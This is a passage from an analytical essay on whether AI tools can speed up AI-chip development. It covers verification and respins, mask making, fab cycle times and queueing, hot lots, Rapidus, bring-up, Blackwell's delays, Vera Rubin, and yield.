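If writing RTL takes four of the 18 months of design in the earlier example, halving that time saves two months at most, and less if verification engineers were already testing finished blocks while designers wrote the others. Avoiding one metal-only respin saves four months, and avoiding an all-layer respin saves six. Even an AI system that wrote all the RTL instantly would save no more time than one that prevented a single metal-only respin. Halving both failure rates in the table would save an average of five to seven and a half months.

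The same arithmetic gives a rule for when to stop verifying. If a respin takes six months, another month of verification saves time overall if it prevents more than one-sixth of a respin on average. An AI tool that shortens design by two months but adds an average of one-third of a respin per project saves no time, and the company still has to pay for the extra masks.

### AI as verifier and as designer

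Optimists about AI verification can point out that other software checks much of the work. If an AI system writes a test that exposes a bug, an engineer can rerun the test and see the failure. If it proposes a proof, a formal tool checks each step. Bad suggestions therefore mainly waste computing time, so an unreliable system can still be useful. Agents could also write the many small properties that formal tools need and that engineers often lack the time to write.

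Mistakes that nobody sees are more dangerous. A faulty design may pass a test that checks for the wrong answer, and a missing test produces no failure to investigate. Chip companies usually have different people write the RTL and the tests, so that one person's misreading of the specification doesn't end up in both. If one AI model writes both, that protection is weaker. Companies can restore some of it by using different models or by having people write the reference that the tests compare the design to. They can also run real software on the design, as Architect Labs did when it ran language models on the FPGA version of Redwood.

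Redwood is also the best public evidence for the optimists, because its engineers found no bugs when they first moved it to an FPGA, though an FPGA doesn't expose the analog and power faults of a manufactured chip. Jalapeño is better evidence on scale, but it would not count as a first-silicon success if the production version is B0.

AI is already common in verification. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 2026 participants used it beyond pilot projects, mainly to debug, write tests and analyze which behaviors the tests covered. The benefits they reported most often were higher productivity and faster debugging. Only 9% described AI as broadly integrated across verification. The main obstacles, which did not include cost, were integration with existing tools, data quality and availability, and trust in AI's results.

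Tool vendors are more ambitious. In July, Siemens (2026) announced "self-verifying" AI workflows for chip design, developed with NVIDIA's software and infrastructure. According to a headline in Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*, the reduction could be up to tenfold.

Pessimists expect AI to produce designs faster than anyone can check them. Something similar had begun before AI agents were common. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that even some companies outside the consumer market had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that nobody was hiring enough people for four times as many tapeouts. If AI makes RTL easier to produce and the number of designs rises again, experienced engineers may give each one less attention. *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, an opinion column in Semiconductor Engineering, argues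 that pressure to have an AI strategy already pushes companies into hasty designs. Foster replied in a comment below the column that specialized AI tools were already bringing more than minor gains in closing gaps in test coverage, sorting bugs and choosing which tests to rerun.

More than four-fifths of participants in the 2026 survey used AI and only 5% had first-silicon success, but these figures don't show that AI is unhelpful. Siemens defined AI broadly enough to include older machine-learning and optimization methods, and companies with the hardest chips may use AI the most. Teams that knew by mid-2026 how many respins their chips had needed must also have finished most of the original verification in 2025 or earlier, with much weaker models. If Siemens keeps to its two-year interval, the 2028 survey will be the first to include many chips verified with the agents of 2026.

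## Making masks and processing wafers

After every tapeout, including respins, a mask shop makes the masks and a fab processes the wafers. For a leading-edge chip, the two stages together take around six months. A project that needs two respins goes through them three times, so shortening either stage can save time more than once.

### Correcting the layout and writing the masks

Light spreads at the edges of a pattern, so a mask that copied the layout exactly would print rounded corners and shortened lines. Before making the mask, engineers run optical proximity correction (OPC) software, which simulates how each shape will print, moves the shape's edges and simulates again until the result matches the layout. A more thorough method, inverse lithography, starts from the desired print and calculates a mask that would produce it. The resulting shapes are often curved and take more computing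 to calculate.

A typical mask set can need 30 million hours of processor time or more, according to NVIDIA, which sells software that moves this work onto GPUs. It says 350 systems with its H100 GPUs can replace 40,000 ordinary ones. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Up Computational Lithography With The Power And Parallelism Of GPUs* describes an inverse lithography run that went from several days to under one day, a speedup of more than 15 times. Some functions ran 40 times faster, but others limited the overall speedup. Kostas Adam of Synopsys describes the same limit in Semiconductor Engineering's *Navigating The GPU Revolution*, where he says that if simulation is 90% of a job, the other 10% limits the overall speedup. By Amdahl's law, that job can't run more than ten times faster, however fast the simulation becomes.

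A machine then draws each mask with electron beams. A commenter on SemiAnalysis' 2022 article on chip design costs wrote that even the fastest machines, which use many beams at once, need about 12 hours per mask. The commenter estimated that TSMC's N5 node uses a number of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) masks in the teens, plus about 50 masks for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. One machine would need about a month to draw those 65 or so masks, so several working in parallel could finish in a week or two. Other machines inspect each mask and repair it where they can, because a defect would print on wafer after wafer.

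*ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for an AI accelerator, estimates that making masks for a leading node takes two to three months, from preparing the data to having masks ready for production. The proposed chip repeats one structure many times, which would reduce the correction work, so a long estimate for ordinary masks makes the proposal look better. The proposal is still a good example of how a design decision could shorten a stage after tapeout.

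Only part of those two to three months delays the chip, because the fab can start before the mask set is complete. A wafer needs its last metal mask months after its first mask. Jalapeño's dates suggest some overlap. Two and a half months for masks, four in the fab and one and a half for packaging would total eight, but OpenAI had samples about six months after tapeout. It may also have paid for priority. For a respin, engineers can reuse the corrections for every layer that hasn't changed, and another commenter on the SemiAnalysis article says later versions lose less time than the first mask set.

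### Days per layer

Wafers travel through the fab in lots, usually of 25. For each mask layer, machines typically clean the wafers, deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, expose the resist through the mask, etch away the uncovered film, strip off the remaining resist and measure the result. Some layers also need polishing, heating or ion bombardment to change the silicon's electrical properties. An advanced wafer can go through 1,400 steps, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate quoted by EmbeddedRelated, a site for electronics engineers.

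The individual steps are short, but the usual rule of thumb is one to two days per mask layer. A practitioner in the SemiWiki forum discussion *Durations of process steps?* said that exposure machines handle more than 250 wafers an hour and polishing machines 60 to 80. At those rates, a lot of 25 wafers spends about six minutes in exposure and 20 to 25 minutes in polishing. In a 2017 interview quoted by EmbeddedRelated, Robert Leachman of UC Berkeley gave an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, and 0.8 days for the best fabs.

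Applying 1.5 days per layer to the available layer counts gives these times:

| Node | Mask layers | Days in the fab |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 60–75 |
| 14 and 10 nm | About 60 | 90 |
| 7 nm without EUV | 80–85 | 120–128 |
| N5 | About 65 | 98 |
| N3 | About 80–85 | 120–128 |

The number of mask layers can fall from one node to the next because EUV prints in one exposure what takes several masks with DUV. Leachman expected about 100 layers at 5 nm without EUV, so at this pace EUV saved about 50 days.

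The N3 row is an estimate that assumes about 50 DUV masks, as at N5. In *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*, written in 2021 before volume production began, SemiAnalysis expected N3 to need 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer. It put the cycle time at about three months for N5 and "much higher" for N3. TSMC doesn't publish full layer counts for N3 or N2. Rapidus, a Japanese foundry, assumes that a 2 nm wafer takes 120 days in a conventional fab. At 1.5 days per layer, that would imply about 80 layers.

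Other estimates are longer. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. In *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a January 2024 talk, the Rapidus executive Ishimaru said a wafer took nearly six months. Four months is a reasonable central estimate for N3, but a given company's lot could easily take a month more or less.

### Why wafers wait

Wafers spend most of that time waiting. The same practitioner put the average cycle time at 2.5 to 3.5 times what a wafer would need in an otherwise empty fab. A wafer that takes 120 days therefore spends 34 to 48 of them being processed and handled.

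Queues form because the work is irregular. Lots wait at furnaces until several can be heated together. Each lot returns to the same group of machines dozens of times, so one breakdown can delay lots at many stages. The machines also need constant attention. Another participant in the forum thread wrote that tools "don't break, they simply sneeze a little", and then somebody has to intervene.

A standard approximation from queueing theory relates the delay to utilization, the share of capacity in use:

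cycle time ÷ time without waiting = 1 + V × u / (1 − u)

Here u is utilization and V measures how irregular the arrivals and processing times are. With perfectly regular work, V is zero and no wafers wait in line until utilization reaches 100%. The table uses V = 0.25 and 37 days of processing, values chosen so that a fab at 90% utilization takes 120 days.

| Utilization | Multiple of time without waiting | Cycle time (days) |
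|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 46 |
| 70% | 1.58 | 59 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 74 |
| 90% | 3.25 | 120 |
| 95% | 5.75 | 213 |

A foundry could cut the cycle time from 120 days to 74 by running at 80% of capacity instead of 90%, but it would lose a ninth of its output. According to SemiAnalysis, an EUV machine cost about $150 million in 2021, and a foundry with more orders than it can fill has little reason to leave such machines idle.

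Better scheduling could shorten the queues without that loss. IT-Online reports that TSMC now computes its schedules on NVIDIA H200 GPUs to streamline the paths wafers take and raise productivity. Suppose AI scheduling raises a fab's effective capacity by 5%. If the foundry starts no more wafers than before, utilization drops from 90% to about 86% and cycle time falls from 120 days to 93. If it starts 5% more wafers, the queues return to their old length. Foundries are more likely to start more wafers when chips are scarce, so AI in the fab may increase volume but leave time to first deployment almost unchanged.

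### Paying to jump the queue

A customer can pay for a "hot lot", which moves to the front of the line at each machine. A chip developer in the forum thread had recently paid TSMC $2.5 million to get a 5 nm lot 10 days sooner. TSMC charged that much because other lots stop to let the hot lot through, and each production line has only a few such slots a month. The price was less than 20% of the mask cost and less than 5% of the chip's NRE cost (the one-time cost of a design, however many chips are made).

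In a fab simulation in *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 94% to 97% of hot (high-priority) lots finished on time under every scheduling method. The choice of method made more difference for ordinary lots. The average cycle time for one ordinary product ranged from about 2.2 to 5.5 times the theoretical minimum.

Suppose one lot in 20 is hot and saves 70 days. If the machines do the same total work, the other 19 lots lose those 70 days between them, or just under four days each. If one lot in four is hot, the other three lose about 23 days each, and if every lot is hot, none saves any time. The other lots' actual delays are longer, because operators sometimes hold a machine idle so it will be free when a hot lot arrives.

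For an AI chip company, $250,000 a day is cheap. If a three-month delay costs billions of dollars, as Wong and colleagues say, each day is worth more than $10 million. The small number of slots is a tighter limit than the price. Hot lots may also help explain how Intel produced new versions of Sapphire Rapids about every two months.

*Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* (Negele, 2025) estimates how long each step takes between tapeout and mass production of a new GPU on an existing node, and suggests possible ways to speed up each one. It concludes that the process could probably go faster if design firms spent more on it than currently makes economic sense. The price of hot lots is consistent with that conclusion. The more a firm values getting a chip earlier, the more of these measures will be worth buying, and an AI developer that expects new chips to speed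 up its own research might value that very highly. But giving one firm priority partly works by delaying others, so the whole industry can't gain as much from it as one firm can.

Companies can also save time by starting production wafers before bring-up is finished. SemiAnalysis had heard in 2021 that an N3 wafer would cost more than $20,000. At that price, starting 10,000 wafers early would risk at least $200 million to save up to four months. This is a poor bet for a first version, which will probably need a respin. It makes more sense for a revised version, when engineers have already found the main faults.

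### When latency matters and when volume does

A hot lot supplies samples. A wafer has room for roughly 60 dies the size of Jalapeño's, so 25 wafers yield at most about 1,500, enough for bring-up but far too few to fill a data center. Ning and colleagues' model covers both situations:

time to market = design + tapeout + fabrication + packaging

fabrication = (wafers ahead in the queue + wafers ordered) ÷ production rate + fab latency

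In the model, "tapeout" means the whole physical design phase, not just the handover at its end. Ning and colleagues set fab latency, the fab cycle time, at 12 weeks for old nodes. It rises from the 20 nm node onward, reaching 20 weeks at 5 nm. Packaging takes at least six weeks at every node, plus time that grows with the number of chips and with how hard they are to test and assemble. The equations have no separate term for making masks, so their time estimates are optimistic on that point.

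Latency accounts for most of the time needed to fill an order when the order is smaller than the production rate multiplied by the latency. For a customer receiving 2,500 wafers a week at 5 nm, that threshold is 50,000 wafers. The table leaves out any queue before production and uses only the baseline packaging time.

| Wafers ordered | Weeks due to volume | Total weeks | Total if fab latency is halved | Time saved |
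|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.1 | 26 | 16 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 30 | 20 | 33% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 46 | 36 | 22% |
| 250,000 | 100 | 126 | 116 | 8% |

Each total measures the time until the last chip is ready, but the first chips are ready after 26 weeks in every row. The top row therefore suits forecasts of first deployment, and the rows near the bottom suit forecasts of total computing power.

Design can speed up a large order by making the chip smaller. If AI shrinks a die by 5% and the customer still wants the same number of chips, a 250,000-wafer order becomes 237,500 wafers and finishes five weeks sooner. For 250 samples, the same reduction saves less than a day. OpenAI's models cut the area of Jalapeño's vector and matrix units, which may therefore help increase the chip's 2028 output more than it helps the first rack arrive sooner.

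Production time also depends on the choice of node. Ning and colleagues estimated how long it would take to produce 10 million copies of Apple's A11 phone processor from scratch, with 100 engineers on physical design. The A11 was originally a 10 nm chip, but they found that 28 nm would be fastest. Newer nodes need more physical design work and more time in the fab, while on much older nodes the same circuit takes up more silicon and so needs more wafers. Cheap AI labor would reduce the newer nodes' disadvantage by shortening physical design, but the extra weeks in the fab would remain.

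Ning and colleagues could not check the model's absolute times because foundries and chip companies keep the necessary data secret. They recommend using the model to compare designs, and it is less reliable for predicting a date.

### Rapidus's attempt to shorten the cycle for everyone

Rapidus, founded in 2022 with Japanese government backing, wants to make speed its main selling point. In a conventional fab, some machines process wafers in batches, so early wafers wait for later ones. Rapidus plans to process wafers one at a time at every step, move them on a grid that avoids congestion, and manage the flow with AI. In the presentation *Up and Running with Rapidus*, chief executive Koike (2025) gave a cycle time of 50 days, compared with 120 for a conventional fab. For the most urgent lots, the figures were 15 days and 50 days.

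The slide labels these figures as in-house research data. They are probably based partly on simulation results that Koike published in 2000 and Ishimaru (2024) later showed. In that simulation, single-wafer processing cut cycle time by 40% with lots of 25 wafers and by 60% with lots of 13. Going from 120 days to 50 is a cut of 58%, close to the 60% result.

For a chip with 80 layers, 50 days means about 0.6 days per layer, already faster than the 0.8 days that Leachman gave for the best fabs. Fifteen days means four and a half hours per layer.

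Rapidus's first test lot, in June 2025, took only 12 days and 18 hours, and the company then measured working 2 nm transistors on it. But a transistor test needs far fewer layers than a finished processor, and the pilot line had been running for only about two months, so few other lots can have been waiting for the machines. By the queueing formula, any nearly empty fab is fast. Rapidus would have to reach 50 days with its machines busy, and in July 2026 it still had no committed volume customer, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

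Single-wafer processing reduces the number of wafers some machines can process, which makes production more expensive and could even lengthen cycle times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. In *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, van Gerven (2025) expects TSMC and Intel to have moved to newer nodes by 2027, so customers would also have to accept an older technology.

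As of early December 2026, Rapidus had not demonstrated any of these cycle times in production. In November it said it still planned to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). Ten days later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company was having trouble making working memory cells, which practically every processor needs, and might miss that date.

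If Rapidus succeeds, a project that needs two respins and would otherwise use ordinary lots could save 70 days on each of its three trips through the fab, or about seven months in total. By Koike's figures, a company that already pays for hot lots elsewhere gets its samples in about 50 days, so Rapidus's standard service would save it no time. The 15-day service would save it about 35 days per trip.

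## Testing first silicon and building systems: Blackwell's 2024 delays

Even if a fab delivers the first wafers quickly, engineers still have to test whether the chip works and then build machines around it. Jalapeño's reliability testing is expected to end about eight months after the first samples, almost as long as the nine months from initial RTL to tapeout.

### Bring-up, step by step

Engineers prepare test boards and firmware while the wafers are in the fab, so they can start testing within hours of receiving samples. At power-on, they raise each supply voltage slowly and limit the current, because a short circuit could destroy one of the few samples. They then check that the clocks run and that the chip responds through a simple debugging port.

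Next they test basic functions one at a time. They read and write control registers, run the memories' self-tests and start the links to HBM and to other chips. Those links are so fast that engineers must tune them on the actual board. Once the parts work separately, the team loads drivers and runs kernels, then whole AI models, and compares the results with those from a simulator or an older chip.

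The team also measures how fast the chip can run and how much power it draws. A sweep of 20 voltages, 20 clock speeds and five temperatures has 2,000 combinations. If each combination takes a minute, one test program takes 33 hours on one chip. Engineers repeat the sweep on chips from wafers that the foundry has deliberately made slightly fast or slow, since production chips will vary in the same way.

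Reliability tests come last because they should use the version that will go into production. Besides short stress tests that look for early failures, companies commonly run 77 chips from each of three lots at about 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If none of the 231 chips fails, the company can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of such chips would fail the same test. By a common formula, six weeks at 125 °C ages a chip as much as about nine years at 55 °C, but only as much as about one year at 85 °C, so engineers also raise the voltage when they test chips that normally run hot. They can't raise the heat and voltage much further without causing failures that would never happen in use.

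Finally, managers release the chip to volume production if yield is acceptable and software can work around the remaining faults. Companies rarely publish timetables for these steps, so the durations below are rough. They assume a large accelerator that doesn't need a respin.

| Step | Rough duration | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Power-on | Hours to days | Preparation |
| Basic functions | 1–4 weeks | Skilled labor |
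| Real software | 1–3 months | Skilled labor and the state of the software |
| Speed, power, voltage and temperature | 1–3 months | Test equipment and number of samples |
| Reliability tests | 2–3 months | Physical aging |

Some steps overlap, so bring-up often takes about half a year in total. Suppose the labor-limited work takes four months and reliability tests take another two and a half. If AI made the labor ten times faster, bring-up would drop from 6.5 months to 2.9. A respin would also repeat much less work, but the reliability tests, which run in ovens, would take up 2.5 of those 2.9 months.

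### Why faults are harder to find in silicon

A simulator can record every signal in every clock cycle, but on a manufactured chip engineers see only what reaches the pins and whatever the designers built the chip to record. A recording memory that holds 4,096 cycles covers about two millionths of a second at 2 GHz. If a wrong value causes a crash one second later, two billion cycles separate the fault from its first visible effect.

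Engineers therefore rerun the program and start the recording earlier each time, which works only if the failure repeats. Failures that depend on temperature, or on which of two signals arrives first, may not repeat. The cause might also be a manufacturing defect, the board or the software. Swapping parts helps, because a fault that appears on every chip is probably in the design, while a fault on one chip is probably a defect.

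Trying a fix is also slower on a real chip than in simulation, where an engineer can edit the RTL and rerun the test. A specialist can cut or add a few wires on the chip with an ion beam, but any bigger change has to wait for a respin. AI agents could help a lot with the search for bugs by reading logs, writing small tests and running experiments overnight. They can't recover a signal that wasn't recorded, so designers who want fast bring-up have to plan for it before tapeout.

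### From chips to a rack

Large customers buy whole systems rather than single GPUs. Blackwell's main product was the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs so closely that software can treat them almost as one. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, describes boards that each hold two GPUs and one ordinary processor, with two boards in each tray. The rack therefore has 18 trays of GPUs, plus nine trays of switches that connect the GPUs. SemiAnalysis also reports that NVIDIA supplied the boards, the switch trays and the copper backplane that carries signals between trays. Other companies assembled the racks.

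Each part needs its own qualification:

- **Boards.** Each GPU draws up to 1,200 watts at less than one volt, which means more than 1,000 amperes. Engineers heat and cool the boards repeatedly to look for cracked solder joints, and check that signals stay clean at full load.
- **Cabling.** The backplane has more than 5,000 copper cables. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a bad connection, about 40% of racks would have at least one.
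- **Liquid cooling.** Carrying away 125 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 °C takes about three liters per second. Each tray has an inlet and an outlet, so a rack has at least 54 couplings that could leak.
- **Power delivery.** Patel and colleagues put the rack at about 125 kilowatts, compared with 12 to 20 for most data-center racks. In training, GPUs start and stop calculating together, so the load can swing sharply, and only a test with a real workload reproduces that well.
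- **Networking.** Technicians run the links for long periods to count errors, first inside one rack and then between many.

Different teams can qualify these parts at the same time, but testing a whole rack requires all 72 GPUs and every other part to work. Hardware that passes can still be unreliable. Patel and colleagues report that NVIDIA recommended keeping at least one tray, which holds four of the 72 GPUs, in reserve so that operators could take faulty GPUs offline.

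The number of new parts matters too. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a Blackwell computer needed seven new types of chip, all entering production at once, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Says Blackwell GPU Design Flaw Affecting Yields Is 100% Fixed*. If each chip had an independent 90% chance of being on time, the chance of all seven being on time would be only 48%.

### Blackwell from announcement to volume

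NVIDIA announced Blackwell in March 2024. The table separates what the company itself said from what journalists and analysts reported.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Announcement | NVIDIA |
| May 2024 | Huang expects shipments to start in the quarter ending in July | NVIDIA |
| May–July 2024 | Customers receive samples | NVIDIA |
| Early August 2024 | A design flaw will delay the chips by three months or more | Press |
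| August 28, 2024 | NVIDIA has changed a GPU mask to improve yield | NVIDIA |
| October 2024 | Huang acknowledges a design flaw and says NVIDIA has fixed it | NVIDIA |
| November 2024 | GPUs overheat in 72-GPU racks, and NVIDIA changes the rack design | Press |
| November 2024–January 2025 | Blackwell production ramps up | NVIDIA |
| January 2025 | The first racks have overheating and connection faults | Press |
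| Spring 2025 | Large cloud companies install NVL72 racks in volume | NVIDIA |

The first public sign of trouble was a report in The Information, which cited two people who help produce the chip and its servers. *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) summarized the report for Fortune. According to a post in the forum thread *Why the Blackwell delay?*, TSMC had planned to start mass production in the third quarter of 2024 but now expected to start in the fourth, after another test run.

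On August 28, NVIDIA confirmed the mask change in its *Form 8-K* (2024) and scheduled the production ramp for its fiscal fourth quarter, which ran from late October to late January. It expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in that quarter and later reported about $11 billion. Quartz reported that Huang told analysts no functional changes had been necessary.

The wasted material cost little by comparison. NVIDIA's gross margin fell by 3.3 percentage points from the previous quarter, and the company attributed the drop mainly to write-downs of low-yielding Blackwell material and a larger share of new products. On revenue of $30 billion, the drop comes to about $1 billion for both causes together.

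Whether Blackwell was late depends on which schedule one uses. Fortune (2024) noted that shipping in the fourth quarter still fell just within the previously announced window of the second half of the year. But it was at least a quarter later than Huang had forecast in May. Patel and colleagues expected shipment volume to be affected more than the date of the first shipments, and the timing of the first racks seems to support that. NVL72 servers had been due in early November, slipped to January and then moved up to early December, according to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*.

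### The flaw between the die and the package

In October 2024, Huang said that the design worked but its yield was low, and that this was "100% NVIDIA's fault". NVIDIA has not publicly explained the flaw in detail. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* reports that the flaw involved the processor die and that TSMC found it late. Patel and colleagues give the most detailed explanation, connecting the flaw to packaging.

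NVIDIA's previous data-center GPU used CoWoS-S, which places the dies on one large slab of silicon. Thin silicon is brittle, so TSMC can't make the slab much bigger than about 3.5 times the largest area that a lithography machine prints in one exposure. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025), a teardown, found two GPU dies of nearly the maximum printable size and eight stacks of HBM in one package. Blackwell needed more room than CoWoS-S offered, so NVIDIA chose CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges inside a larger organic layer connect neighboring dies. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use it.

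Organic materials expand more than silicon when heated. With typical values, heating a 50 mm package by 200 °C stretches an organic board about 0.12 mm more than silicon. That is more than twice the usual spacing between the solder bumps under a die, so the package can warp and connections can fail. The bridges between the two GPU dies also need very accurate placement because they carry ten terabytes per second.

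Patel and colleagues relayed rumors that NVIDIA had to redesign the bridges, the GPU die's top few metal layers and its bumps. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia partners indirectly confirm Blackwell B200 GPU delay* points out that nobody had officially confirmed the thermal explanation. But the explanation fits what NVIDIA confirmed, because a mismatch between die and package would lower yield without any error in the logic, and moving wires and bumps would require a new GPU mask.

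The timing also suggests a metal-only respin. ITPro's *Jensen Huang just issued a big update on Nvidia's Blackwell chip flaws* gave late October as the expected date for mass production to resume. An all-layer respin takes about six months, so it would have had to start by late April, before Huang told investors that shipments were about to begin. If only the top metal layers changed, TSMC could have finished wafers already most of the way through the fab.

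Patel and colleagues reported that NVIDIA also planned to avoid the package with the B200A, a single-die GPU that could use the older CoWoS-S packaging. It would go into an air-cooled rack of 36 GPUs drawing 40 kilowatts, which NVIDIA was trying to ship within six months of starting the design. Cheaper design labor could let a company keep a simpler fallback ready for each risky choice, but each fallback would still need its own masks, wafers and tests.

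### Faults in the racks

In August 2024, Patel and colleagues listed overheating, leaking couplings, power delivery problems and complicated boards, but considered most of these minor. Later reports were more serious. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's data center Blackwell GPUs reportedly overheat, requiring rack redesigns*, people familiar with the matter told The Information that GPUs had overheated in 72-GPU racks, causing design changes and delays. In January 2025, TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* relayed another report of overheating, along with faulty connections between chips, in the first racks. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had reportedly cut some orders.

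These reports rest largely on unnamed sources, and the cuts in orders don't show how much computing arrived late, since customers could buy other NVIDIA systems instead. The best evidence of a real delay is that racks due in November didn't reach volume until the spring. The chip's low yield probably caused part of that delay, because engineers couldn't test many full racks without enough working GPUs.

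| Problem | Likely cause | Approximate delay | Could better design automation have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low GPU yield | Interaction between die and package | 3 months | Possibly, by simulating dies and package together |
| Overheating racks | System engineering | Up to 3 more months, shared with the row below | Partly, with thermal simulation |
| Leaks and bad connections | System engineering and assembly | Included above | Mostly not |
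| Logic errors | None publicly known | None | Not applicable |

The delay lengths are estimates based on the dates above. Logic errors, the most common reason for a respin, apparently caused none of the delays, so writing RTL faster and verifying logic better would not have made Blackwell arrive sooner after tapeout.

Existing software that simulates heat and mechanical stress across the dies, bridges and board might have caught the yield problem, and AI could set up and run far more of these simulations than engineers have time for. But the results depend on how the materials behave and how accurately the factory places each part, and nobody had run CoWoS-L at this volume before. NVIDIA and TSMC could have taken more measurements on test packages first, but that would have required factory time as well as labor.

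Cooling is easier to check by calculation. NVIDIA considered an air-cooled rack of 64 GPUs but dropped it. Patel and colleagues calculated that the rack would draw closer to 70 kilowatts than the planned 60, and that cables would block much of the airflow around switches giving off nearly 1,500 watts in one thin tray. An AI system could do this kind of analysis for thousands of candidate layouts. It would help much less with finding a badly seated coupling, which technicians do by pressurizing the rack and looking for leaks.

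### Vera Rubin in late 2026

NVIDIA's next generation has had a smoother start. The company announced full production in January 2026, which seems too soon after the reported October 2025 tapeout because chips spend about four months in the fab. Either October was the tapeout of a revised version, or "full production" meant that TSMC had started the wafers. If it was a revised version, NVIDIA took longer to get from first tapeout to shipment than the October date implies.

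By June some observers doubted Vera Rubin's schedule. Suppliers dismissed those doubts and expected the ramp to begin in the third quarter, according to *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026). Huang rejected further reports of manufacturing problems on July 15, according to *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay* (Hsiao, 2026).

The racks then shipped in the quarter that ended on October 25, about a year after the reported tapeout. NVIDIA gave no shipment count, but Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, lists racks running at five cloud companies, including Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Shilov (2026) reports, in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in that first quarter. That is nearly twice what Blackwell earned in the first quarter of its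 ramp, though prices differ between the two generations.

The largest cloud companies also installed Vera Rubin faster, putting it into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). Experience probably helped. Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's third 72-GPU rack, after the GB200 and GB300, so customers already had the cooling, the power supply and technicians who knew the system.

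NVIDIA's next rack, Kyber, won't have that advantage. It puts 144 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips in one enclosure and was meant to house Rubin Ultra, the GPU planned for 2027. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). NVIDIA denied the delay. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites suppliers who thought a delay was unlikely to change the chip roadmap. In November, NVIDIA still had Rubin Ultra scheduled for 2027.

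Both could be true if Rubin Ultra can ship in an older rack. Customers would then get the new chip on time, but without the larger group of closely linked GPUs. A customer who needs that larger group would lose at least as much time to a 12-month rack delay as OpenAI saved on the whole design of Jalapeño.

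## Yield and the supply of wafers, packaging and memory

Once a chip and its rack work, the number of systems that reach customers depends on how many working dies, packages and memory stacks the chip company can get, and on whether data centers have the power to run them. A faster design process doesn't increase any of these supplies, but a better design can get more out of them, for example by increasing the number of working dies on each wafer.

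### The yield formula

A particle of dust or a break in a single wire can ruin a die. Larger dies are more likely to contain such a defect, so fewer of them work. Engineers often estimate yield with this formula:

Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α)

Y is the share of dies that work, A is the die area in square centimeters, and D is the defect density, the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. A low α means that defects tend to cluster, which raises yield because five defects on the same die ruin only one die instead of five.

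An 8 cm² die, slightly smaller than Jalapeño's, has 0.8 defects on average if D is 0.1. With α = 3, the yield is then (1 + 0.8/3)^(−3), or about 49%. If D falls to 0.05, the yield rises to about 69%. A wafer has room for roughly 64 dies of this size, so the number of good dies rises from about 31 to 44, an increase of about 40%.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of a 4 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die | Good 8 cm² dies per wafer |
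|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69% | 28% | 11% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 49% | 28% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 69% | 49% | 31 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 82% | 69% | 44 |

The formula covers only random defects. A mistake in the design, such as the one that lowered Blackwell's yield, can ruin dies or packages no matter how clean the factory is.

### How defect density falls

Foundries start a new process node with a high defect density, D, and bring it down over months and years. They can't observe D directly, so they test dies, count the working ones and solve the formula for D. To find the causes, engineers inspect wafers between steps to see where new defects appear, and they map the dies that fail. A ring of failures near the wafer's edge suggests a problem with a coating or polishing machine, while a failure at the same spot in every exposure suggests a flaw in the mask. After each fix, they wait for more wafers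 to go through the remaining steps before they know whether it worked.

More wafers give engineers more data. TSMC is ramping N2 in several fabs at once with the same recipes, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* suggests that this may speed up learning. TSMC says N2's yield is improving faster than N3's did, even though N2 uses a more complicated transistor. It also says that validating new machines and bringing them to volume production takes over 20% less time with AI.

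The first products on a new node are often phone processors, which are small. At a defect density of 0.4 per cm², 69% of 1 cm² dies work but only 11% of 8 cm² dies do. The low yield of large dies reduces the value of finishing an accelerator early on a new node. For example, if finishing an 8 cm² design a year sooner means making it at a defect density of 0.2 per cm² instead of 0.1, each wafer yields 44% fewer good dies. Accelerators on an older node such as N3 are much less affected.

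### Spare circuits and smaller dies

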